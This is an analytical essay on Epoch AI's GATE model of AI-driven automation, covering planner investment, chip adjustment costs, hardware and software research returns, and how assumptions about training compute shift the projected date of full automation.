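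GATE treats all training as one continuous run whose total computation never shrinks. Chips wear out at 30% a year, but training lets the planner use them to produce abilities that last. Once AI can do every task, further training has no value in the model, and the planner stops training.

The planner's goal is the lifetime welfare of an average household. GATE's welfare formula discounts the future at 5% a year and values an extra dollar less when people are richer. Together these give the return that an investment must earn:

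required return = 5% + 1.45 × growth of consumption per head

If consumption per head grows 3% a year, the planner accepts any investment that earns more than about 9%. If AI makes it grow 20% a year, the required return rises to 34%, because people who will soon be much richer have less reason to save.

No formula gives the best plan, so Epoch AI searches for it numerically. *GATE* describes the method, called gradient descent. The computer starts with a guess at every spending share for 160 years, 800 numbers in all, and keeps adjusting them in whatever direction raises welfare until it stops improving. Epoch AI reports only the first 80 years because the model's end date distorts choices made near it. The search can settle on a plan that no small change would improve, even though a very different plan would be better. To catch this, Epoch AI also solves a simpler version with far fewer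 choices and checks that it doesn't do better.

The planner has full foresight, knowing from the first day how much computation AI needs to do each task and how much output will follow. An optional setting replaces this certainty with a list of possibilities, including some in which AI stalls before it can do every task.

### Chips now or better chips later

Money spent on chips provides computing capacity straight away, but more than three-quarters of that capacity has worn out after five years. Hardware research provides no computation itself but makes every later chip cheaper, so its value depends on how many chips the planner expects to buy.

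Suppose the planner adds $1 billion to a $100 billion research budget. With GATE's duplication exponent of 0.14, the extra research raises year-end price-performance by 0.14 × 27.5% × 1%, or about 0.04%. If the world buys $200 billion of chips a year, the improvement saves $77 million a year, and the research takes 13 years to pay for itself even without discounting. At a 9% required return, the savings are worth less than $0.7 billion, so a planner who expected chip purchases to stay flat would cut the research budget. If the world buys $2 trillion of chips a year, the same research pays for itself in 16 months.

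Extra money at first appears to achieve far more in software research than in hardware research, but this result depends on a spending estimate that is probably much too low. GATE puts spending on software research at $5 billion a year and the growth of software efficiency at 70%, so an extra $1 billion raises efficiency by about 2%. That is 50 times the effect on hardware, and it applies to chips already installed. Epoch AI calculated the $5 billion as 50,000 researchers paid $100,000 each, which leaves out the computation they use for experiments. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose review of GATE was published by Epoch AI, believes that laboratories use more computation for research than for training or for useful work. If the true budget were $50 billion, an extra $1 billion would raise efficiency by only 0.2%.

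### What it costs to hurry

GATE has no stock of factories. The planner can't build a chip plant, a data centre or a power station, and pays instead for the difficulty of expanding quickly through adjustment costs. These depend on how much computation the planner adds in a year as a share of the existing stock, written x here:

cost relative to the frictionless price = ((1 + a × x)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × a × x)

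The frictionless price is what the computation would cost if a dollar always bought H. By default, the adjustment timescale a is 2 years and the exponent χ, which sets how steeply costs rise, is 4.

If the planner adds half the existing stock in a year, the price is 3.75 times the frictionless price, because 1 + a × x is 2 and (2⁴ − 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × 0.5) is 3.75. If the planner adds as much as the existing stock, the price is (3⁴ − 1) ÷ (4 × 2 × 1), or 10 times the frictionless price.

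| Computation added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost, relative to the frictionless price | Cost of the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 30% (replaces what wears out) | 2.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 50% | 3.75 times | 8 times |
| 100% | 10 times | 27 times |
| 149% (actual pace since 2022) | 21 times | 63 times |

Ordinary capital is much easier to expand. Adding an amount equal to the existing stock in one year would cost only 1.5 times the frictionless price.

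The evidence for the two chip parameters is thin. Epoch AI based the timescale on how long it took to build 635 chip factories between 1990 and 2020. It had no estimate for the exponent, but chose one higher than the 2 that economists usually assume for ordinary capital because the chip industry depends on specialised machines and materials. Across the ranges Epoch AI allows, doubling the new computation to match the whole stock could cost from 2.3 to 156 times the frictionless price.

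Epoch AI's documentation also gives an incorrect example of what the timescale means. It describes a planner who spends as much in a year as the existing stock is worth, with a timescale of one year and an exponent of 2, and says adjustment costs consume about 70% of the money. The formula gives 27% for those values and 63% for the actual defaults.

In the other review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub called GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer justification. The last row of the table supports his criticism. The world's stock of AI computation has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which means buyers added about 149% of the stock each year, including replacements. By the formula, they should have paid 21 times the frictionless price. They paid roughly the list price of an H100, which GATE uses as its frictionless price, and that price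 was falling.

One likely reason is that chipmakers could move production lines from other products to AI chips, so AI computation could grow much faster than the industry as a whole. They can do this only so far, and the memory shortage of 2026 suggests that they now have less room to do it, so the formula may describe the next few years better than the last few. But it is far too strict for 2025. If the stock starts at 10²⁹ FLOP a year, the low end of the estimates Epoch AI cites, then GATE's $200 billion buys only about a quarter of the computation it would buy without friction. The stock grows by about 21% in the first year, while the real stock more than tripled.

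The formula also raises the price of replacement chips. A factory that already makes enough chips to replace worn-out ones doesn't need to expand to keep doing so, yet the planner pays 2.3 times the frictionless price for them every year. A separate stock of factories would avoid this, because the planner would pay once to build a plant and could then use it for years.

Greenblatt thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how AI earns money that then pays for more chip factories. He also asked whether AI could speed up their construction, either by automating the work or by bypassing the existing supply chain. GATE keeps this timescale fixed throughout the simulation, and Greenblatt called this kind of assumption "fatal" because it amounts to ignoring AI that outperforms people. If robots and AI managers halved the timescale to one year, doubling the stock would cost 3.75 times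 the frictionless price instead of 10 times.

### A better chip from the same factory

GATE applies adjustment costs to FLOP rather than to chips or wafers, which weakens the effect of hardware research when the industry is expanding quickly.

Suppose the planner is spending enough to add 100% of the stock in a year, at 10 times the frictionless price, and a new design then doubles H. For the same money, the planner gets only 28% more new computation that year, even though a factory could make the new chip on the same number of wafers and so produce twice the computation. In GATE's formula, the 80 in the earlier calculation becomes 160, the fourth root of 161 is 3.56, and (3.56 − 1) ÷ 2 is 1.28. If the design were ten times better, the planner would get 2.2 times as much new computation.

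These figures follow from the published formula, and the true answer lies between 28% and 100%. Some improvements, such as a move to a denser manufacturing process, need new factories, and others, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, use more silicon. Shorter number formats and better circuit layouts need neither. Counting wafers would also bring the formula closer to the recent record. TSMC projects that wafer demand for AI chips will grow 60% a year, compounded continuously, about half as fast as computation. With the same allowance for replacement, that means adding about 90% of the stock each year. The cost would be about 8 times the frictionless price rather than 21 times, still far above what buyers paid.

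Adjustment costs delay the benefit of better chips without removing it. If chip spending stays flat, doubling H eventually doubles the stock of computation either way, but reaching half of that gain takes 4.8 years with GATE's default adjustment costs and 2.3 years without them. Software improvements avoid these costs because they apply to chips the planner already has. The choice of unit therefore gives GATE's planner an extra reason to prefer software research to hardware research.

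Andrey Fradkin, one of two economists who discuss GATE in the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, would have left out this part of the model. He thought it required too many assumptions about the form of each equation, and preferred to let the planner invest directly in effective compute, with a single number for how productive that investment is. That would be enough for someone interested only in economic growth. But the simpler version wouldn't let a modeller study what happens if governments double chip research, or if Nvidia's designers run out of ideas while chip factories keep growing.

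### The R&D wedge

A planner who makes everyone as well off as possible counts all the benefits of research, including those that go to competitors and customers, while a firm counts only what it can earn. Markets therefore tend to spend less on research than the planner would, and a forecast based on the planner's choices will show progress that is too fast. Epoch AI added an optional setting called the R&D wedge to correct for this, with a default of 8 and a range of 2 to 20. It applies to hardware and software research but not to chip purchases, so switching it on moves money from research to chips.

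Epoch AI describes the effect of a wedge of 8 inconsistently. In *GATE*'s account of the solution method, the planner underestimates the returns to research by a factor of eight, sets a spending plan for the whole simulation on that basis, and never corrects the estimate. Epoch AI then runs the economy with the true returns, so research works better than the planner expected. In the documentation, however, the wedge also lowers the real returns to research, an assumption Epoch AI calls "quite conservative". Elsewhere in the paper, too, the wedge makes research less productive.

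The equation printed in both documents matches neither account. It divides research spending by 8 inside a term with an exponent of λ − 1, or −0.86, which multiplies the return on an extra dollar by about six and would encourage research. This is presumably a misprint, since Epoch AI's simulations don't show a research boom.

The next table shows how much the interpretation matters if a planner without a wedge would spend $100 billion on hardware research and the value of better chips stays the same.

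| What a wedge of 8 means | Research the planner chooses | Growth of H per year |
|---|---|---|
| No wedge | $100 billion | 27.5% |
| Planner wrongly believes that seven-eighths of the money is wasted | $71 billion | 26.2% |
| Seven-eighths of the money really is wasted | $71 billion | 19.6% |
| Planner believes an extra dollar earns an eighth of its true return | $9 billion | 19.6% |

In the second row, the wedge has little effect because λ is so low. Losing seven-eighths of the money slows progress by only a quarter, so the planner has little reason to cut the budget. In the last row, the planner cuts research by 91%, yet chips still improve at nearly 20% a year. Under either reading, the wedge can't slow hardware progress much if λ is 0.14. Its effect would be much larger if λ were 0.4.

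Golub thought that studying such wedges was the easiest way to extend GATE. He pointed out that, apart from research spillovers, the planner would make the same choices as a competitive market if that market were complete enough, meaning that people could trade and insure against everything that mattered to them. He also doubted that the wedge must go in the direction Epoch AI assumes. Firms racing to become a monopoly may spend more on research than is good for society, and they don't pay for the risks that AI imposes on others. Both arguments are stronger for AI software than for chips, because a few established companies do most chip research and the dangers of chips are less direct.

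### Budgets set in advance

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions of the same general form, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The model has no planner; the user chooses how fast spending on each grows. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains the central rule, which Davidson calls "wake-up". Spending keeps growing at about its current rate until companies and governments realise what AI could be worth, and then it grows faster. By default this happens when AI can do about 6% of cognitive tasks.

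In the Full Takeoff Model, hardware research spending grows 17% a year after wake-up whether its return is 5.2 or 1.8, so a lower return slows chip progress only through the research equation. A firm whose research produced a third as much as expected would presumably spend less. A planner in GATE would too, so a lower return in that model also shrinks the research budget.

Answering a reader's questions after the report came out, Davidson called his model's lack of any explicit incentive to invest "a significant weakness". For example, he said, if AI companies can't capture much of the value they create, they may never raise the money for training runs that cost far more than $5 billion, and AI would then advance more slowly than the model predicts. He mentioned that Epoch AI was working on a model in which investment responds to expected profit. That model became GATE.

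One practical advantage of the preset rule is that Davidson's budgets start from what companies actually spend and grow at rates with some historical precedent. GATE's planner sets budgets from scratch, and its first-year plan is very different from actual spending.

### The planner's spending and the world's

Epoch AI reported when it announced *GATE* in March 2025 that the model's default planner immediately invests about 20% of world output in AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Three months later, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) estimated the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24% of output. This $25 trillion is about 80 times the $305 billion that GATE assumes the world was spending on AI chips and research that year.

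The planner invests heavily in chips despite steep adjustment costs. Starting from a stock of 10²⁹ FLOP a year, spending $20 trillion on chips in one year would buy only about five times as much computation as spending $200 billion, at an average of 75 times the price without adjustment costs. Potlogea and Ho argue that this could still be worthwhile because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value. Bringing full automation forward even slightly would therefore justify enormous spending.

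Potlogea and Ho then asked why nobody is investing on this scale. An R&D wedge of 10 hardly changed the planner's initial investment, which makes sense if most of the money goes to chips, since the wedge doesn't affect them. When they gave the planner a 50% chance that AI would never do more than 30% of tasks, investment fell from 24% of output to about 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion. Other explanations they suggest include fear of future regulation or taxes, the cost of robots for physical work, and investors' tendency to follow one another. They couldn't identify a main cause, and they concede that investors may know something that GATE leaves out. They still see the gap as some evidence that the world is investing too little.

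The gap is better evidence against the model's starting point. With its default settings, GATE also predicts that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. On the podcast, Fradkin and his co-host Seth Benzell put the chance at about one in a thousand. An investment plan that depends on that growth is no guide to what firms should spend. Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that the early years of a simulation can differ a lot from the real world, because the planner chooses the best path without regard to what anyone is doing now.

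Actual spending is rising fast from a much lower base. Buyers spent $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, about 0.2% of world output. If price-performance improves by 32% to 49% a year while the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold, spending must be growing 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach roughly $330 billion to $370 billion in 2026, though expensive memory may have pushed the real figure higher. This estimate covers only chips, not the buildings and power supplies around them.

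Individual companies show the same trend. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at an annual rate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of this money is rent for chips that cloud companies have already bought, so adding it to chip sales would count those chips twice.

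If chip purchases kept growing at 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year, they would pass 10% of today's world output in the early 2030s. GATE's planner passes that level in the first year. The extra money affects chip prices much less than it affects the number of chips and how soon a training run could reach the size that GATE requires for full automation. Even if the planner raised hardware research 80-fold, to $8 trillion a year, price-performance would grow 51% a year instead of 27.5%.

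## How much do these assumptions move the date of full automation?

Hardware research could still matter for the date of full automation even if 80 times as much research spending only brings the growth of price-performance to 51% a year. Its importance depends on how much of the remaining progress toward full automation has to come from cheaper chips, which can be estimated from GATE's default settings.

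### A ledger in orders of magnitude

GATE's training requirement, T, is 10^36.5 effective FLOP. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used 5 × 10²⁵, or 10^25.7, so the gap is 10.8 orders of magnitude.

Developers can close part of the gap by letting a trained AI compute for longer on each problem. In Epoch AI's documentation, using 100 times as much computation at run time has the same effect as a training run ten times larger, up to a 100,000-fold increase. That maximum increase lowers the training requirement by 2.5 orders of magnitude, to 10³⁴.

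| Source of the increase | Orders of magnitude | Still to find |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the 2025 run and T | | 10.8 |
| Extra computation at run time | 2.5 | 8.3 |
| Better software, up to GATE's limit | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| All of 2025's run-time capacity, used for training for a year | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Cheaper chips, more spending and accumulation over the years | 2.0 | 0 |

The 2.3 comes from Epoch AI's estimate that, at the start of 2025, the world could use 10²⁸ FLOP a year to run AI, 200 times the compute used in the largest training run.

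A tenfold rise in chip spending would supply one of the two orders of magnitude in the last row, and chips improving at GATE's default rate would supply the other in about nine years. That is enough only if every other source delivers its maximum, which would take software a very long time because GATE slows software progress as it nears its limit, just as it does for hardware. From a starting rate of 70% a year, software gains 2.1 orders of magnitude in ten years and 3.1 in twenty, even if research budgets grow fast enough to cancel fishing-out. For full automation to come within ten years, hardware, spending and accumulation have to supply 3.9 orders of magnitude, not 2.0.

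The software limit is itself a guess. Epoch AI considered three arguments for it. One, based on the amount of information in a standard set of images, suggested that ten orders of magnitude of improvement were possible. Another, based on the computation in a human's first 30 years, suggested twelve. Epoch AI adopted the third estimate of four, which assumed only that the gains since 2014 would repeat. In its documentation, it allows for anything from 2 to 12.

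The next table repeats the ledger for other values of the training requirement T. Epoch AI's range for T is 10³³ to 10⁴¹, based on the distribution in Cotra's biological anchors report.

| Training requirement (T) | Gap after extra run-time computation | Left for cheaper chips, spending and time |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 4.8 | none |
| 10³⁵ | 6.8 | 0.5 |
| 10^36.5 (default) | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| 10³⁹ | 10.8 | 4.5 |
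| 10⁴¹ | 12.8 | 6.5 |

The default ceiling on price-performance allows five orders of magnitude of progress, and the bottom of Epoch AI's range allows three. Either is enough at the default T. If T is 10⁴¹, the default ceiling is 1.5 orders of magnitude too low, and the planner would have to make up the difference by spending about 32 times as much on chips as in 2025, or 6% of today's world output.

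GATE's compute requirement for full automation probably contains an error in units. It uses Cotra's estimate of 10^36.5, which is the computation that training would take with 2020 algorithms, but GATE counts effective compute in units of 2025 software. If software efficiency grew 70% a year in between, it rose 33-fold, and Cotra's figure becomes about 10³⁵ in GATE's units. With Davidson's slower assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, the correction is 0.6 orders of magnitude instead of 1.5. Epoch AI makes no adjustment. One could defend the higher figure by arguing that physical work makes full automation harder than the task Cotra had in mind, but Epoch AI doesn't give that reason.

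### From orders of magnitude to years

GATE's planner decides spending, research and training together, so the effect of any one setting is hard to isolate. A much simpler calculation can do it. Suppose that the world buys $1 trillion of chips a year by the time full automation is close, about five times the 2025 figure, and that one year's purchases spend one year on training. They perform $1 trillion × H × S effective FLOP. Reaching 10³⁴ then requires H × S to rise 10,000-fold from its 2025 value, which is four orders of magnitude. With GATE's starting growth rates and limits, and research budgets that just cancel fishing-out,

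orders of magnitude gained = 4 × (1 − e^(−years ÷ 13.2)) + 5 × (1 − e^(−years ÷ 41.9))

The first term is software and the second is hardware. Together they reach 4 after 13.8 years, in late 2038, with 2.6 from software and 1.4 from hardware.

The calculation leaves out adjustment costs and any help that AI gives to research, so its dates are not forecasts. The differences between the rows below are more informative than the dates themselves. In the two rows with a surge, research spending rises tenfold in 2025 and takes four years to affect the chips on sale.

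| Change to the calculation | Full automation | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2038 | |
| Ceiling on H of 10²¹ | 2039 | 0.8 years later |
| Ceiling on H of 10²⁵ | 2038 | 0.3 years earlier |
| Fixed trend of 27.5% a year, no ceiling | 2037 | 1.1 years earlier |
| Flat research budget, return of 5.2 | 2039 | 0.3 years later |
| Flat research budget, return of 1.8 | 2039 | 0.8 years later |
| Research surge, λ = 0.14 | 2037 | 1.4 years earlier |
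| Research surge, λ = 0.4 | 2035 | 3.7 years earlier |
| Chips start at 9% a year, the rate of Dally's process gains | 2046 | 7.8 years later |
| Chip purchases of $10 trillion a year | 2034 | 4.6 years earlier |
| Software limit of 100 | 2047 | 8.6 years later |
| T of 10³⁵ | 2032 | 6.5 years earlier |
| T of 10³⁸ | 2048 | 9.9 years later |

Varying the ceiling across Epoch AI's whole range, which spans a factor of 10,000, moves the date of full automation by only about a year. GATE's two documents disagree about the return to research, and that difference moves the date by half a year. The duplication exponent λ matters more, but only if research spending rises a great deal.

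The date of full automation depends heavily on the pace of hardware progress, but only weakly on most of the settings that modellers use to control that pace. If the easy design gains ran out now and only Dally's process gains remained, full automation would come almost eight years later. If chips stopped improving altogether, it would never come at $1 trillion a year, because software gains alone would approach but never reach four orders of magnitude.

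T affects the date of full automation more than any other assumption. Raising T a thousandfold, from 10³⁵ to 10³⁸, moves the date by 16 years, and Epoch AI's range for T spans a factor of 100 million.

### Able to do every task, at a price

In GATE, full automation means that AI can do every task, which is not the same as being worth using for every task. Extra run-time computation is expensive for the tasks that depend on it. For the hardest task, the computation needed to match one worker for a year is

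10²⁴ × (T ÷ largest training run)²

as long as the run is smaller than T. With a run of 10³⁴, T is 316 times larger, and one digital worker needs 10²⁹ effective FLOP a year. That is about as much as all the world's AI chips could do at the start of 2025. In the simple calculation, a dollar of chips provides 10²² effective FLOP a year by 2038, so each of these workers would need $10 million of chips, which lose $3 million of value a year.

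Workers worldwide earn about $14,000 a year on average, based on Potlogea and Ho's figure for total pay. For AI to do the hardest task at that price, the training run and price-performance would both have to improve further, which takes until 2043 in the simple calculation. The true gap is probably shorter than five years. GATE's tasks complement one another, so the pay of people doing the last unautomated tasks would rise far above today's average, and employers would accept a more expensive machine.

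### What Epoch AI has published

When Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, it reported that the world in the model can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, even with modest returns to hardware and software research. Investment in computing passes 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time of release, and during automation the economy grows 2 to 20 times as fast as its recent average of 3% a year. These results all depend on GATE's assumption that every task becomes automatable with enough computation and innovation.

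Automating most tasks takes much less computation than automating all of them. In GATE, the automated share stays at 10% until effective compute comes within a set distance of T, by default 5.9 orders of magnitude (55% of the original gap). The share then rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Allowing for extra run-time computation, AI starts to take over new tasks once a training run passes about 10²⁸ effective FLOP, and it can do half of all tasks at 10^30.7. With $1 trillion a year spent on chips, H × S would have to rise only fivefold from its 2025 level to reach the halfway point, which takes less than two years. The date of half automation therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly spending grows, and there is no time for hardware research to affect it.

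The economic effects also come early. In Potlogea and Ho's default simulation, growth can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year between 50% and 70% automation. They tried to reduce growth in the model by adding an R&D wedge, uncertainty among investors, and workers who can't change tasks. With all three, the economy still grew 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

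Epoch AI counts T and the returns to research among GATE's most important settings, based on experience with the model. In late November 2026, GATE's documentation still described a sensitivity analysis as planned. Potlogea and Ho come closest to providing one. They say GATE's predictions are sensitive to key parameters, but less so than they had believed. However, they vary the add-ons and the strength of bottlenecks between tasks, not the hardware settings.

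The simple calculation is consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion about T, but the return to hardware research matters less in it. That return could matter more in GATE because its planner can raise research budgets enormously as output grows, though with λ at 0.14 even this has a limited effect.

Small differences between GATE simulations are hard to interpret. The model advances in one-year steps and divides tasks into 20 groups when it assigns AI workers, so it can't resolve most of the hardware shifts in the table. According to *GATE*, the search for the best plan may also fail to converge for extreme parameter values, and the interactive version usually shows a warning when this happens. Epoch AI says that the outputs depend on the chosen assumptions and are not its forecasts. It recommends them for studying the general dynamics of automation and considers the numbers much less reliable.

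*GATE* raises another problem that could make cheaper chips less useful than any of these calculations suggest, since buying more chips wouldn't help if they sat idle waiting for data from one another. It cites Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), who found that delays in moving data between chips can severely limit training beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. In the simple calculation, software is 400 times as efficient by 2038, so a run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP takes about 2.5 × 10³¹ physical FLOP, just above that range.

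### Davidson's tests

Davidson's summary for Open Philanthropy shows how the Full Takeoff Model's date changes with T and compares it with the date from Cotra's model, which uses a fixed path for chip prices. The dates are not strictly comparable because Davidson's is for AI that can automate all cognitive work, a higher bar than Cotra's transformative AI.

| T, with 2020 algorithms | Cotra | Davidson | Difference |
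|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
| 10³⁶ | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 10³⁹ | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

Davidson lists the last difference as 8 years, but the dates in the same row are 12 years apart, so one of the three numbers must be wrong.

A thousandfold rise in T delays Davidson's date by six years, much less than in the simple calculation. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI that can do part of the work already speeds up hardware research, software research and the economy, so a higher T leaves more time for this feedback to build up. Davidson estimates that the feedback brings full automation forward by about six years. A faster rise in the share of world output that goes into the largest training run brings it forward by another two years, and the option of computing for longer at run time by about five.

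Davidson also varied each parameter between a cautious and an aggressive value while holding the others fixed, and ranked the parameters by their effect on takeoff speed, the time from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The seven most important were, in order:

1. T
2. the range of computation between 20% and 100% automation
3. the penalty for doing research in parallel, which is the duplication exponent λ
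4. the return to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how much the remaining human tasks hold research back
7. the limit on exchanging training for run-time computation

The return to hardware research, the ceiling, and the delay between research and sale do not appear in the ranking. That fits the simple calculation, in which λ also matters more than the return. But the ranking is for takeoff speed, and a parameter can move the date of full automation without changing the speed much. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the web page that introduces the model, calls the analysis "superficial".

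Davidson's simulations also show when hardware research has its effect. The next table gives median doubling times, in years, at different distances from full automation.

| Years before full automation | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software efficiency | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

Until five years before full automation, chips improve more slowly than on Cotra's fixed trend of one doubling every 2.5 years. Nearly all the acceleration falls in the last two years, when price-performance doubles roughly five times instead of once. If manufacturers could make the new chips and laboratories could install them within months, the extra doublings would multiply compute per dollar by more than ten. In practice, a large part of that gain would arrive after full automation, too late to bring the date forward.

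Davidson ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters to combine the uncertainties. The median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, with a 10% chance of 2030 or earlier and a 20% chance of 2070 or later. When Davidson used a distribution for T with a median of about 10³¹, the median date moved to 2034. For the main analysis, *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* instead gives a median date of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years rather than 2.9. The two-year difference between these median dates is larger than the effect of most of the hardware settings on the date.

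### How much computation does full automation need?

Davidson concedes that a median of 10³⁶ is high compared with some other estimates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who gave feedback on both Davidson's report and GATE, has used a median of 3 × 10²⁹, more than a million times lower. Kokotajlo argued that a lower T should usually go with a smaller gap in computation between 20% and 100% automation, and set the gap to two orders of magnitude instead of Davidson's best guess of four. He also doubled the return to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better. With these values, the Full Takeoff Model projects that AI does 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and that progress becomes explosive in mid-2028.

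The biological evidence is too imprecise to settle the matter. Cotra estimates that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. Developers have already used more than that in single training runs, so if AI learned as efficiently as people do, computation would no longer be an obstacle. But nobody knows how much of a person's ability comes from evolution, which took far more computation than any one lifetime. Most of the disagreement about T is about how much of evolution's computation developers have to repeat.

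Events since 2025 give a weak lower bound on T. If the largest training run has grown fivefold a year from GATE's starting value, as the trend on Epoch AI's dashboard suggests, and software efficiency has grown 70% a year, the largest run in late 2026 is worth about 4 × 10²⁷ effective FLOP. Adding the full 2.5 orders of magnitude for run-time computation brings this to about 10³⁰. AI still can't do every economic task, so under GATE's rules T must be higher than 10³⁰. On the same trends, a T of 3 × 10²⁹ would have been within reach by the spring of 2026. Someone who holds Kokotajlo's estimate can reply that run-time computation helps less than GATE allows, or that nobody has yet paid for 100,000 times the usual run-time computation on the hardest tasks.

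The lower T is, the less hardware research can change the date of full automation. With T at its default and λ at 0.4, the research surge brought the date forward by 3.7 years. With T at 10^34.5, the simple calculation puts full automation in mid-2030 without a surge, and the surge brings it forward by only half a year. If T is low enough for full automation by 2028, a surge that began in 2025 doesn't change the date, because the first better chips reach the market in 2029. Short timelines depend on the chips that factories can already make and how many of them companies buy.

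### What a fixed chip price leaves out

Many forecasts have no equation for hardware research. Some extrapolate the growth of training computation or AI abilities, which reflects past hardware progress without separating it from other causes. Others estimate how fast AI could improve its own software on existing chips.

Replacing GATE's hardware equation with a fixed trend makes little difference if full automation is less than about five years away. In the simple calculation, it moves the date by about a year even when full automation is 14 years away. A forecaster who expects the cheap design gains to run out could also use a fixed trend with a lower rate.

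Assuming a fixed trend in hardware price-performance is a bigger problem for a government deciding whether to fund chip research, or whether export controls would slow a rival's progress, because the trend doesn't change with research spending. The assumption also matters more the later full automation comes, because research results then have time to be used in chip production.

Forecasts that hold the chip supply constant concern what some AI researchers call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve one another so quickly that new hardware plays no part. Potlogea and Ho say that GATE can't represent this as it is usually described, because in the model software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy were growing by more than 1,000% a year. If the process took a few months, forecasters would be right to leave out hardware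 research, since no chip goes from idea to data centre that quickly. But the number and quality of chips in place when it began would still depend on the research and purchases of the previous decade, so a software-only forecast has to get its estimate of that stock from another source.

### GATE's starting values in late 2026

GATE's simulation starts in January 2025, so there is now almost two years of evidence to check its inputs against. Its figure for the largest training run, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from then, it would have reached nearly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2025, above the top of GATE's range. By December 2026 it would be between 10²⁷ FLOP, counting from GATE's start date, and 6 × 10²⁷, counting from Gemini Ultra's announcement.

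Correcting the starting value reduces the tally by up to 0.7 orders of magnitude but barely moves the date. Training computation grows so quickly that most of the total comes from the last year or two, so the date depends on how much computing capacity the world has then.

GATE assumes $200 billion of chip spending in 2025, close to the roughly $196 billion that buyers spent. But the stock of chips has grown much faster than GATE's adjustment costs would allow at that level of spending. To match the real growth, GATE's planner would have to spend around $20 trillion in the first year, almost exactly what the default simulation assigns to AI. The default simulation therefore has a realistic amount of computing in its first year, but at about 100 times the price that buyers paid.
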